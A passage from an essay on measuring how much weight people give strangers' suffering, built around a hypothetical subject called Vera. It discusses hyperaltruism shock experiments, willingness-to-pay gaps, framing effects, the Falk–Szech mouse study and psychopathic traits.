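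The experiments count heavily against the simple claim that people help only to escape an unpleasant sight. They are weaker evidence about Vera, because Batson's helpful students had watched one person they thought was like them, while Vera's strangers are numerous, unseen and unknown to her. Vera may be more like the students who felt little in common with Elaine, most of whom left when they could.

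Vera's weight depends only on whether she responds to the strangers' suffering or to her own awareness of it. The tester can find out which by offering her two options. In the first, the strangers suffer but she will believe that they don't. In the second, they don't suffer but she will believe that they do. If she wants only to avoid future distress, she will choose the first. If she chooses the second, that is good evidence of a positive weight, because she accepts distress for the strangers' sake. Someone who believes that all motives are selfish could still say that Vera wanted to avoid a moment of discomfort while choosing, but that moment would have to matter more to her than all the distress that follows.

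### What Vera would pay

The tester now tells Vera that strangers are about to suffer a million hours of severe pain for reasons that have nothing to do with her, and asks for the most she would pay to prevent it. She says €50, though she has more. If h(s) = s, her weight is €50 divided by 1,000,000, or €0.00005 per hour. That is half the lower limit she set by refusing €100 for the same pain. She also refused €100,000, which is 2,000 times what she would pay.

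A steeper harm function can't explain this, because both answers are about a million hours, and w·h(1,000,000) can't be both €50 and at least €100,000. It could only reconcile her answers about different numbers of hours, such as one hour and a million. The diminishing value of extra money doesn't explain it either. If her utility were the logarithm of her wealth, the two answers would be consistent only if she owned barely more than €50.

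People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990), students who had just received a coffee mug wanted about $7.12 to part with it, but students without one would pay only about $2.87. A third group, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at about $3.12. This group faced the same final outcomes as the owners, so most of the gap seems to come from treating the mug as something to lose. Vera may likewise see the €100,000 as payment for giving up the strangers' safety, and the €50 as the price of buying it.

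John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell (2002) reviewed many such studies and found that the selling price averaged about seven times the buying price. The ratio tends to be higher for things that people don't normally trade, such as clean air. But even a tenfold gap would raise Vera's €50 to only €500, far below €100,000.

More likely, she objects to causing the pain. When she refused the €100,000, accepting would have made the strangers suffer. This time they will suffer unless she steps in. If preventing the pain is worth €50 to her, not being the one who causes it must be worth at least another €99,950. Yet she caused an hour of pain for a cent, so k was less than a cent in that case. She can't have a rule against causing any pain at all, but she may have one against taking part in something monstrous and not think a single hour of pain counts.

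The tester can check this with an offer that combines the two situations. Somebody else is about to make the strangers suffer the million hours. Vera can prevent it for free, but she gets €100,000 if she doesn't. The money and the pain are the same as in the offer she refused, but now she would be letting the pain happen, not causing it. If she takes the money, her earlier refusal came from a rule against causing harm. If she refuses again, she may object to profiting even from pain she didn't cause, or the large sum may have made her think about the strangers more seriously than the request for a payment did.

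Her €50 looks like better evidence of concern than her refusals, because she breaks no rule by keeping it, but it isn't conclusive. So far she has only said that she would pay, and the people in Cambridge were far more generous in hypothetical choices than in real ones. She might also be willing to pay to think well of herself or to win the tester's approval. Bénabou and colleagues point out that the amount people will pay for a good cause includes the value they place on their image. If that value accounts for all €50, her weight on the strangers' suffering could still be zero.

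The €50 could also be too low. Vera may think other people should share the cost. If she believes a hundred people ought to pay €50 each, preventing the pain might be worth up to €5,000 to her, and she could be refusing to pay because she doesn't want to pay other people's shares.

To narrow down the subject's motive, the tester can ask for the €50 in cash that nobody can trace to her and make clear that no one else will contribute. The tester can also ask what she would pay if another donor were certain to prevent the pain anyway. If she would still pay €50, she is paying for the act of giving itself, because her money no longer changes how much anyone suffers.

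## What people do when a stranger's pain earns them money

Psychologists have put people in a small version of Vera's position, with real money and real pain. In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) let people trade money for themselves against electric shocks, some to themselves and some to a stranger, and estimated how much each shock was worth to the person choosing.

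The University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* describes how experimenters formed 80 pairs, made one member of each the decider and the other the receiver, and told nobody who their partner was. Everyone first felt some mildly painful shocks, matched to their own pain threshold. Deciders knew that the receiver's shocks would match the receiver's threshold. Each decider then sat alone at a computer and made 150 to 160 choices, such as one between 7 shocks for £10 and 10 shocks for £15. No option had more than 20 shocks or £20. The decider would receive the shocks in half the choices and the receiver in the other half, but the decider would always get the money. At the end, the experimenters carried out one choice, and they kept all the choices secret.

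Someone who turns down the extra £5 in that example because of the three extra shocks values avoiding each shock at £1.67 or more. A long series of such choices gives a more precise figure. On average, deciders gave up 20p to spare themselves a shock and 40p to spare the stranger one. To add a shock, they wanted 30p for themselves and 50p for the stranger. Fradera (2014), in *A shocking result*, summarises this as needing about twice as much money to hurt a stranger as to hurt oneself, which is exact for preventing shocks and a little high for adding them.

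Psychologists call this pattern hyperaltruism because Edgeworth and most later theorists expected people to value a stranger's welfare at only a fraction of their own. Participants also took longer to decide about shocks to the stranger, and those who slowed down most were the most altruistic.

### The model and its two ends

Crockett and her colleagues fitted a formula much like Vera's to each decider's choices. Suppose one option brings Δm more pounds and Δs more shocks than the other. The extra value of choosing it is

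ΔV = (1 − κ)·Δm − κ·Δs

The parameter κ (kappa) measures aversion to harm on a scale from 0 to 1. Each decider has one κ for their own shocks and another for the receiver's. They are indifferent between the options when ΔV is zero, which happens at a price per shock of

Δm/Δs = κ/(1 − κ)

This price is w, with shocks in place of hours. If κ is 0, the price is zero and the decider will deliver any number of shocks to the stranger for any profit. If κ is 0.5, the price is £1 per shock. As κ approaches 1, the price grows without limit. *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making* describes a decider at this extreme as refusing to deliver one more shock even for a huge sum.

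People don't always choose the option they value more, so the model turns ΔV into a choice probability, 1/(1 + e^(−β·ΔV)). When β is large, the decider almost always chooses the option they value more, but when β is near zero, they choose each option about half the time.

The full model also includes a factor λ for how much more losses count than gains. When someone earns money by adding shocks, the shocks are the loss, and the price is λ·κ/(1 − κ). When someone pays to remove shocks, the money is the loss, and the price is κ/(λ·(1 − κ)). The first price is λ² times the second. For the stranger's shocks, the average prices of 50p and 40p fit a λ of about 1.12. To explain the gap between the €100,000 that Vera refused and the €50 that she offered, λ would have to be at least 45.

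A κ fitted to these choices is weak evidence of how someone would choose when a million hours of pain are at stake. The researchers assumed that harm is proportional to the number of shocks, and a range of 20 shocks is too narrow to show whether this holds for thousands. If a decider's rate is 50p per shock, the formula predicts that they would accept £600,000 for a million shocks to strangers, but nobody has any evidence that they would. The shocks were also mild and brief, unlike the pain in Vera's offers.

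### What the stranger's higher price means

The 2014 results could mean that people care more about a stranger's pain than about their own, or that they value money less when they earn it by hurting somebody. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018) point out in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* that κ is only an exchange rate between money and pain, so it can't tell these explanations apart.

Suppose a decider minds a stranger's shock exactly as much as their own, at 35p, but values each pound earned from the stranger's pain at only 80p. They will ask for about 44p (35p divided by 0.8) for the stranger's shock, even though they care no more about the stranger than about themselves.

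Brain scans support this second explanation. Yu and colleagues describe a study in which the dorsal striatum, part of the brain's valuation network, responded less to money gained by shocking others than to money gained by shocking oneself. The difference was larger in more hyperaltruistic people. The study found no brain area whose response to the other person's pain, compared with one's own, varied with hyperaltruism in the same way. These findings concern differences between people, so they don't rule out that everyone also minds the stranger's pain.

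Hyperaltruism was less common in two experiments without a profit. In *Social redistribution of pain and money*, people divided shocks between themselves and someone else, and 15 of 47 (32%) kept more than half. In an earlier experiment with painfully cold water, 16 of 54 (30%) gave the other participant less than half of the time in the water. In Crockett's task, over half of people were hyperaltruists. A reluctance to profit from other people's pain would also explain this difference.

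If people discount money earned from a stranger's pain, their w will look larger than it is. But a partial discount can't raise the price above zero for someone with a weight of zero, because they will take any amount that is still worth something to them.

Uncertainty may also explain the higher price. Deciders know how much a shock hurts them but can only guess how much it hurts the receiver. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) suggests that deciders may be cautious in case the receiver finds the shocks unbearable. If so, they are really concerned for the stranger, and uncertainty increases that concern.

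People's generosity also depended on what they could do for others. At the end of the 2014 experiment, participants could give some of their winnings to charity, and gave 20% on average. Volz, Welborn and Gobel (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, replicated the reluctance to profit from a stranger's shocks, but found that people were unwilling to take shocks themselves to benefit a stranger. The weight people put on a stranger's pain therefore doesn't predict the weight they put on a stranger's gain.

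### Drugs, imagined shocks and losses

In most repetitions of the task, people have put a higher price on a shock to a stranger than on a shock to themselves, but the size of the gap has varied a good deal. In the 2015 study, Crockett and colleagues gave 175 volunteers either a placebo or a drug before they chose. Both placebo groups showed the gap again, though the evidence was not strong in either (p = 0.043 and p = 0.023). The table gives average prices per shock.

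| Condition | Own shock | Stranger's shock |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, paying to prevent a shock | 20p | 40p |
| 2014, accepting money to add a shock | 30p | 50p |
| 2015, placebo in the citalopram study | 35p | 44p |
| 2015, citalopram | 60p | 73p |

Citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin, nearly doubled both prices without changing how much the shocks hurt. Levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, had no clear effect on either price but reduced the gap between them, and people who took it gave the receiver about ten more shocks over the session than people on placebo. Since one dose of a common medicine can move a weight from 44p to 73p, the weight reflects a person's temporary state as well as a lasting trait.

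In *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* (2020), Contreras-Huerta, Lockwood and colleagues moved the task online, where participants only imagined the money and the shocks. In the first study, 113 people chose the less harmful option in 46% of trials when a stranger would get the shocks and in 37% when they would get them themselves. In the second, with 212 people, the figures were 42% and 37%. These percentages depend on the offers, so they don't measure how often people are kind in general. Only the difference between stranger and self is informative, because the researchers used comparable offers for both.

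The second online study came closest to a failed replication. The average κ was 0.41 for the stranger and 0.36 for oneself, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). The simple percentages did differ significantly, and so did the κs when the researchers combined the two studies. FeldmanHall and colleagues showed in their own work with shocks that imagined choices are poor evidence about real ones, so a weak result here doesn't count for much against the laboratory findings.

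A more serious problem appeared when Zhang, Ni and Li (2025) changed gains into losses in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*. In the gain version, a person might choose between gaining €10 with 3 shocks and €15 with 10 shocks. In the loss version, they might choose between losing €15 with 3 shocks and €10 with 10 shocks. In both versions, the more painful option leaves them €5 better off and adds seven shocks.

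Among 80 people, κ was higher for the stranger than for oneself in the gain version, as in the earlier studies. In the loss version the gap disappeared (p = 0.41), and people chose the more painful option more often. Zhang and colleagues doubt that loss aversion is the cause, because it should make people more sensitive to money in decisions about both themselves and others, and the researchers found no sign that the relative sensitivity to money had changed.

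The researchers think people see earning money from a shock as harming someone, but see accepting a larger loss to prevent a shock as helping. In a second experiment with 46 people, participants were more likely to describe the gain version as harming others. Each participant took the test twice, once after a nasal spray of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, and once after a placebo. The gap again vanished for losses after the placebo but came back after oxytocin, when participants also became more likely to see the loss version as harmful.

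People chose the painful option more often after taking oxytocin than after taking the placebo, so oxytocin didn't make them kinder overall. It restored hyperaltruism only in the sense that it restored the difference between how they treated the stranger and how they treated themselves.

### One weight or several

Under the formula U = m − w·h(s), a person's price per shock is the same whether they are gaining money or avoiding a loss. Money they already have cancels when they compare two options, so €5 for seven shocks should be equally attractive in both cases. If someone wants €0.50 per shock to make a profit but €0.35 to avoid a loss, no single value of w fits both prices.

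One could defend the weight by attributing the extra 15 cents to discomfort with profiting from harm, rather than to concern about the harm itself. The loss version would then give the better estimate of concern about suffering, because it removes most of that discomfort. But the prospect of a loss may instead distract people from a stranger's pain that they do care about, in which case the gain version would give the better estimate. We can't determine from the choices alone which explanation is right.

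The instability weakens claims about the size of a weight more than claims that it is zero. In the loss version, people still gave the stranger some weight, but no longer more than they gave themselves.

Changing the framing from gains to losses can also test whether Vera's weight is zero. If it were, the change would not affect her choices about strangers, because she would take the better sum every time. A person whose choices about a stranger's shocks reliably change with the framing is responding to something besides the money. That rules out pure self-interest, though the other motive could be a dislike of looking or feeling like someone who harms others.

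### Ten euros for a mouse

In 2013, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment on whether people would let a mouse die for money. They told each participant that he or she controlled the fate of one mouse, and showed pictures of a mouse and a video of one being humanely killed, according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013). Some participants decided alone whether to take €10 and let their mouse die, and just over 45% of them took the money.

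Others traded in a market. In the simplest version, a seller and a buyer bargained over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013) reports that 72% were willing to trade. In a larger market of seven buyers and nine sellers, 76% were willing, and the average price of a mouse's life fell to €5.10. Falk concluded that people in markets violate their own moral standards.

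The individuals answered once, but the traders bargained repeatedly and had many chances to give in, which weakens the comparison between them. Suppose a trader has a 12% chance of giving in during each round. Over ten rounds, the chance of giving in at least once is 1 − 0.88^10, or about 72%. So repetition could raise the share of people who trade even if the market didn't change their values.

Falk and Szech could answer this objection with their results for ordinary goods. According to *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a press release from the University of Bonn, individuals and traders differed little when the goods had no moral significance. Szech says this is because nobody needs to share guilt or find excuses in such cases. This is some evidence that markets have a special effect on moral choices, but the objection remains, because people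 rarely struggle with temptation when they sell an ordinary good, so repeated opportunities may matter less there.

The larger market has another flaw as a measure of concern. Suppose seven buyers each want one mouse and eight of the nine sellers are willing to trade. If the ninth seller refuses, the buyers can still get their seven mice from the other eight. The refusal saves one mouse and condemns another, so a seller who cared a great deal about mice in general might reasonably take the money.

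As in the mandarin case, the death is nearly painless, so refusing the money shows concern about the mouse's life or about killing it, rather than a weight on suffering. In another version, individuals faced a list of prices, and 27.1% refused even €50, according to a passage quoted in *Markets Tempt*. About 22% of participants in the simple market and 24% in the larger one also never traded.

### A hundred euros or a human life

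The experiment in Bonn by Bénabou and colleagues put a human life at stake instead of a mouse's. When participants chose in secret between €100 and a donation large enough to save one life on average, 41.2% took the money.

That share seems hard to reconcile with the shock results. At 44p per shock, sparing strangers about 230 mild shocks is worth £100, and few people would say that 230 mild shocks are as bad as a death from tuberculosis. The participants were different people in different countries, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the two results suggest that people put a much higher price on harm they cause than on harm they could prevent. The deciders in London would have delivered the shocks, whereas the participants in Bonn would have left patients they had never met without treatment. The deciders' small gifts to charity also fit this explanation.

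Taking the €100, like accepting the mandarin's fortune, is weak evidence of indifference, because it shows only that saving a life was worth at most €100 to that person. Taking 10 cents would have been much stronger evidence.

### Whether anyone measures at zero

Averages don't show how many people give strangers' pain no weight. An average price of 44p could come from a thousand people who all want 44p, or from 560 who want nothing and 440 who want £1.

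In the first online study by Contreras-Huerta and colleagues, κ for the stranger averaged 0.45 with a standard error of 0.03. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of the number of people, 113, gives a standard deviation of about 0.32. For the second study it is about 0.29, the same as if people were spread evenly over the whole scale from 0 to 1. The estimates therefore vary widely, and some are probably close to zero. We can't work out how many from these figures, because they would also fit a group with clusters near both ends of the scale.

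An estimate of zero sets only an upper limit on a person's weight, as Vera's acceptances did. Suppose the lowest offer in the task is £2 for 20 extra shocks to the receiver, or 10p per shock. Anyone whose price is below 10p accepts every offer, and their choices fit every κ from 0 to 2/22, or about 0.09, equally well. Their price is therefore somewhere between nothing and 10p per shock and can't be distinguished from zero. Occasional mistakes widen this range.

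Zhang and colleagues restricted κ to values between 0 and 1, so their model would give Otto, who would pay for a stranger to suffer, the same κ of 0 as an indifferent person.

The online studies might have excluded Otto. Contreras-Huerta and colleagues included four attention checks in which one option offered both more money and fewer shocks, and two of these involved shocks to a stranger. They excluded anyone who got any of the four wrong, which removed 2 people from the first study and 19 from the second. Most of them were probably careless, but someone who gave up money to make the stranger suffer more would also have failed, so the remaining sample can't show how common such people are. The experiments on people who pay to harm others are better suited to finding them.

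### Psychopathic traits

People with psychopathic traits, such as callousness and a lack of guilt, seem the most likely to give others' suffering a weight near zero. In the 2014 study, Crockett and colleagues found that people with more of these traits were less averse to shocks for a stranger, but also less averse to shocks for themselves. The University of Oxford suggests that antisocial behaviour could therefore come from a general insensitivity to harm.

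Vera describes a different attitude. She minds her own pain as much as anyone does and says only that strangers' pain doesn't matter. The next table compares her claim with two invented deciders.

| Person | Price of own shock | Price of stranger's shock |
|---|---|---|
| Typical decider | 35p | 44p |
| Low aversion to all harm | 3.5p | 4.4p |
| Vera, by her own account | 35p | 0p |

The person in the second row puts the stranger's pain above their own, although their very low prices might make them look callous. Those prices may reflect a need for money rather than insensitivity to pain, since κ is an exchange rate and somebody who badly needs money will have low prices for both kinds of shock. A researcher who wants to find people like Vera should look for those who set a normal price on their own shocks and a price near zero on the stranger's.

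The data in *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy*, a later study of people with dementia, are compatible with a general loss of harm aversion, as in 2014. Each extra point on the psychopathy rating went with a fall of 0.0083 in aversion to harming others and 0.0063 in aversion to harming oneself, with standard errors of about 0.003 for both. The two links were similar in size, though the first was statistically significant (p = 0.005) and the second fell just short (p = 0.06). Callous and unemotional traits went with lower aversion in both cases.

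The online studies make it doubtful that psychopathic traits have a separate effect. Contreras-Huerta and colleagues scored how well people treated others by combining the gap between the κ for strangers and the κ for oneself with willingness to work for a stranger's reward. People with a colder emotional style scored lower, but this part of psychopathy overlapped so much with low empathic concern and emotional apathy that it added little to the prediction once the researchers controlled for those. A low price may also reflect a lack of guilt. Gong, Brazil and colleagues (2019), in *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness*, link psychopathic traits to a weaker wish to avoid guilt. If a typical decider wants 44p partly to make up for feeling guilty, someone who feels no guilt will ask for less even if they care just as much about the stranger.

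A low weight in one task may not carry over to another. In the online studies, people with a higher κ for strangers were also more willing to work for a stranger's reward (a correlation of 0.30). *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (Contreras-Huerta, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory study in which 61 people made similar choices, squeezing a handle to earn money for a stranger. The correlation there was only 0.10, which could easily be chance. A study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.30 about a third of the time, so the two results may not conflict.

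At least a week later, the laboratory participants also judged how blameworthy it was to make the harmful choices they had faced. Of the 61 participants, 97% blamed other people to some degree for choices they were likely to make themselves. A person can therefore take money for a stranger's pain and still think that doing so is wrong, so a low κ is poor evidence that someone sees nothing bad in the pain.

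### Vera in the shock experiment

Vera would almost certainly get a κ of 0 for strangers. She accepted a cent for an hour of a stranger's severe pain, so she would take any offer that paid her at least a cent more for giving a stranger up to 20 mild shocks.

The experiment would therefore miss any concern that led her to pick the painless option in the equal-cost comparisons and to refuse €100 for a million hours of pain. Adding choices in which both options pay the same would help, but to tell her apart from Lena, the experimenters would need to offer a few pence for thousands of shocks, and they could hardly deliver that many.
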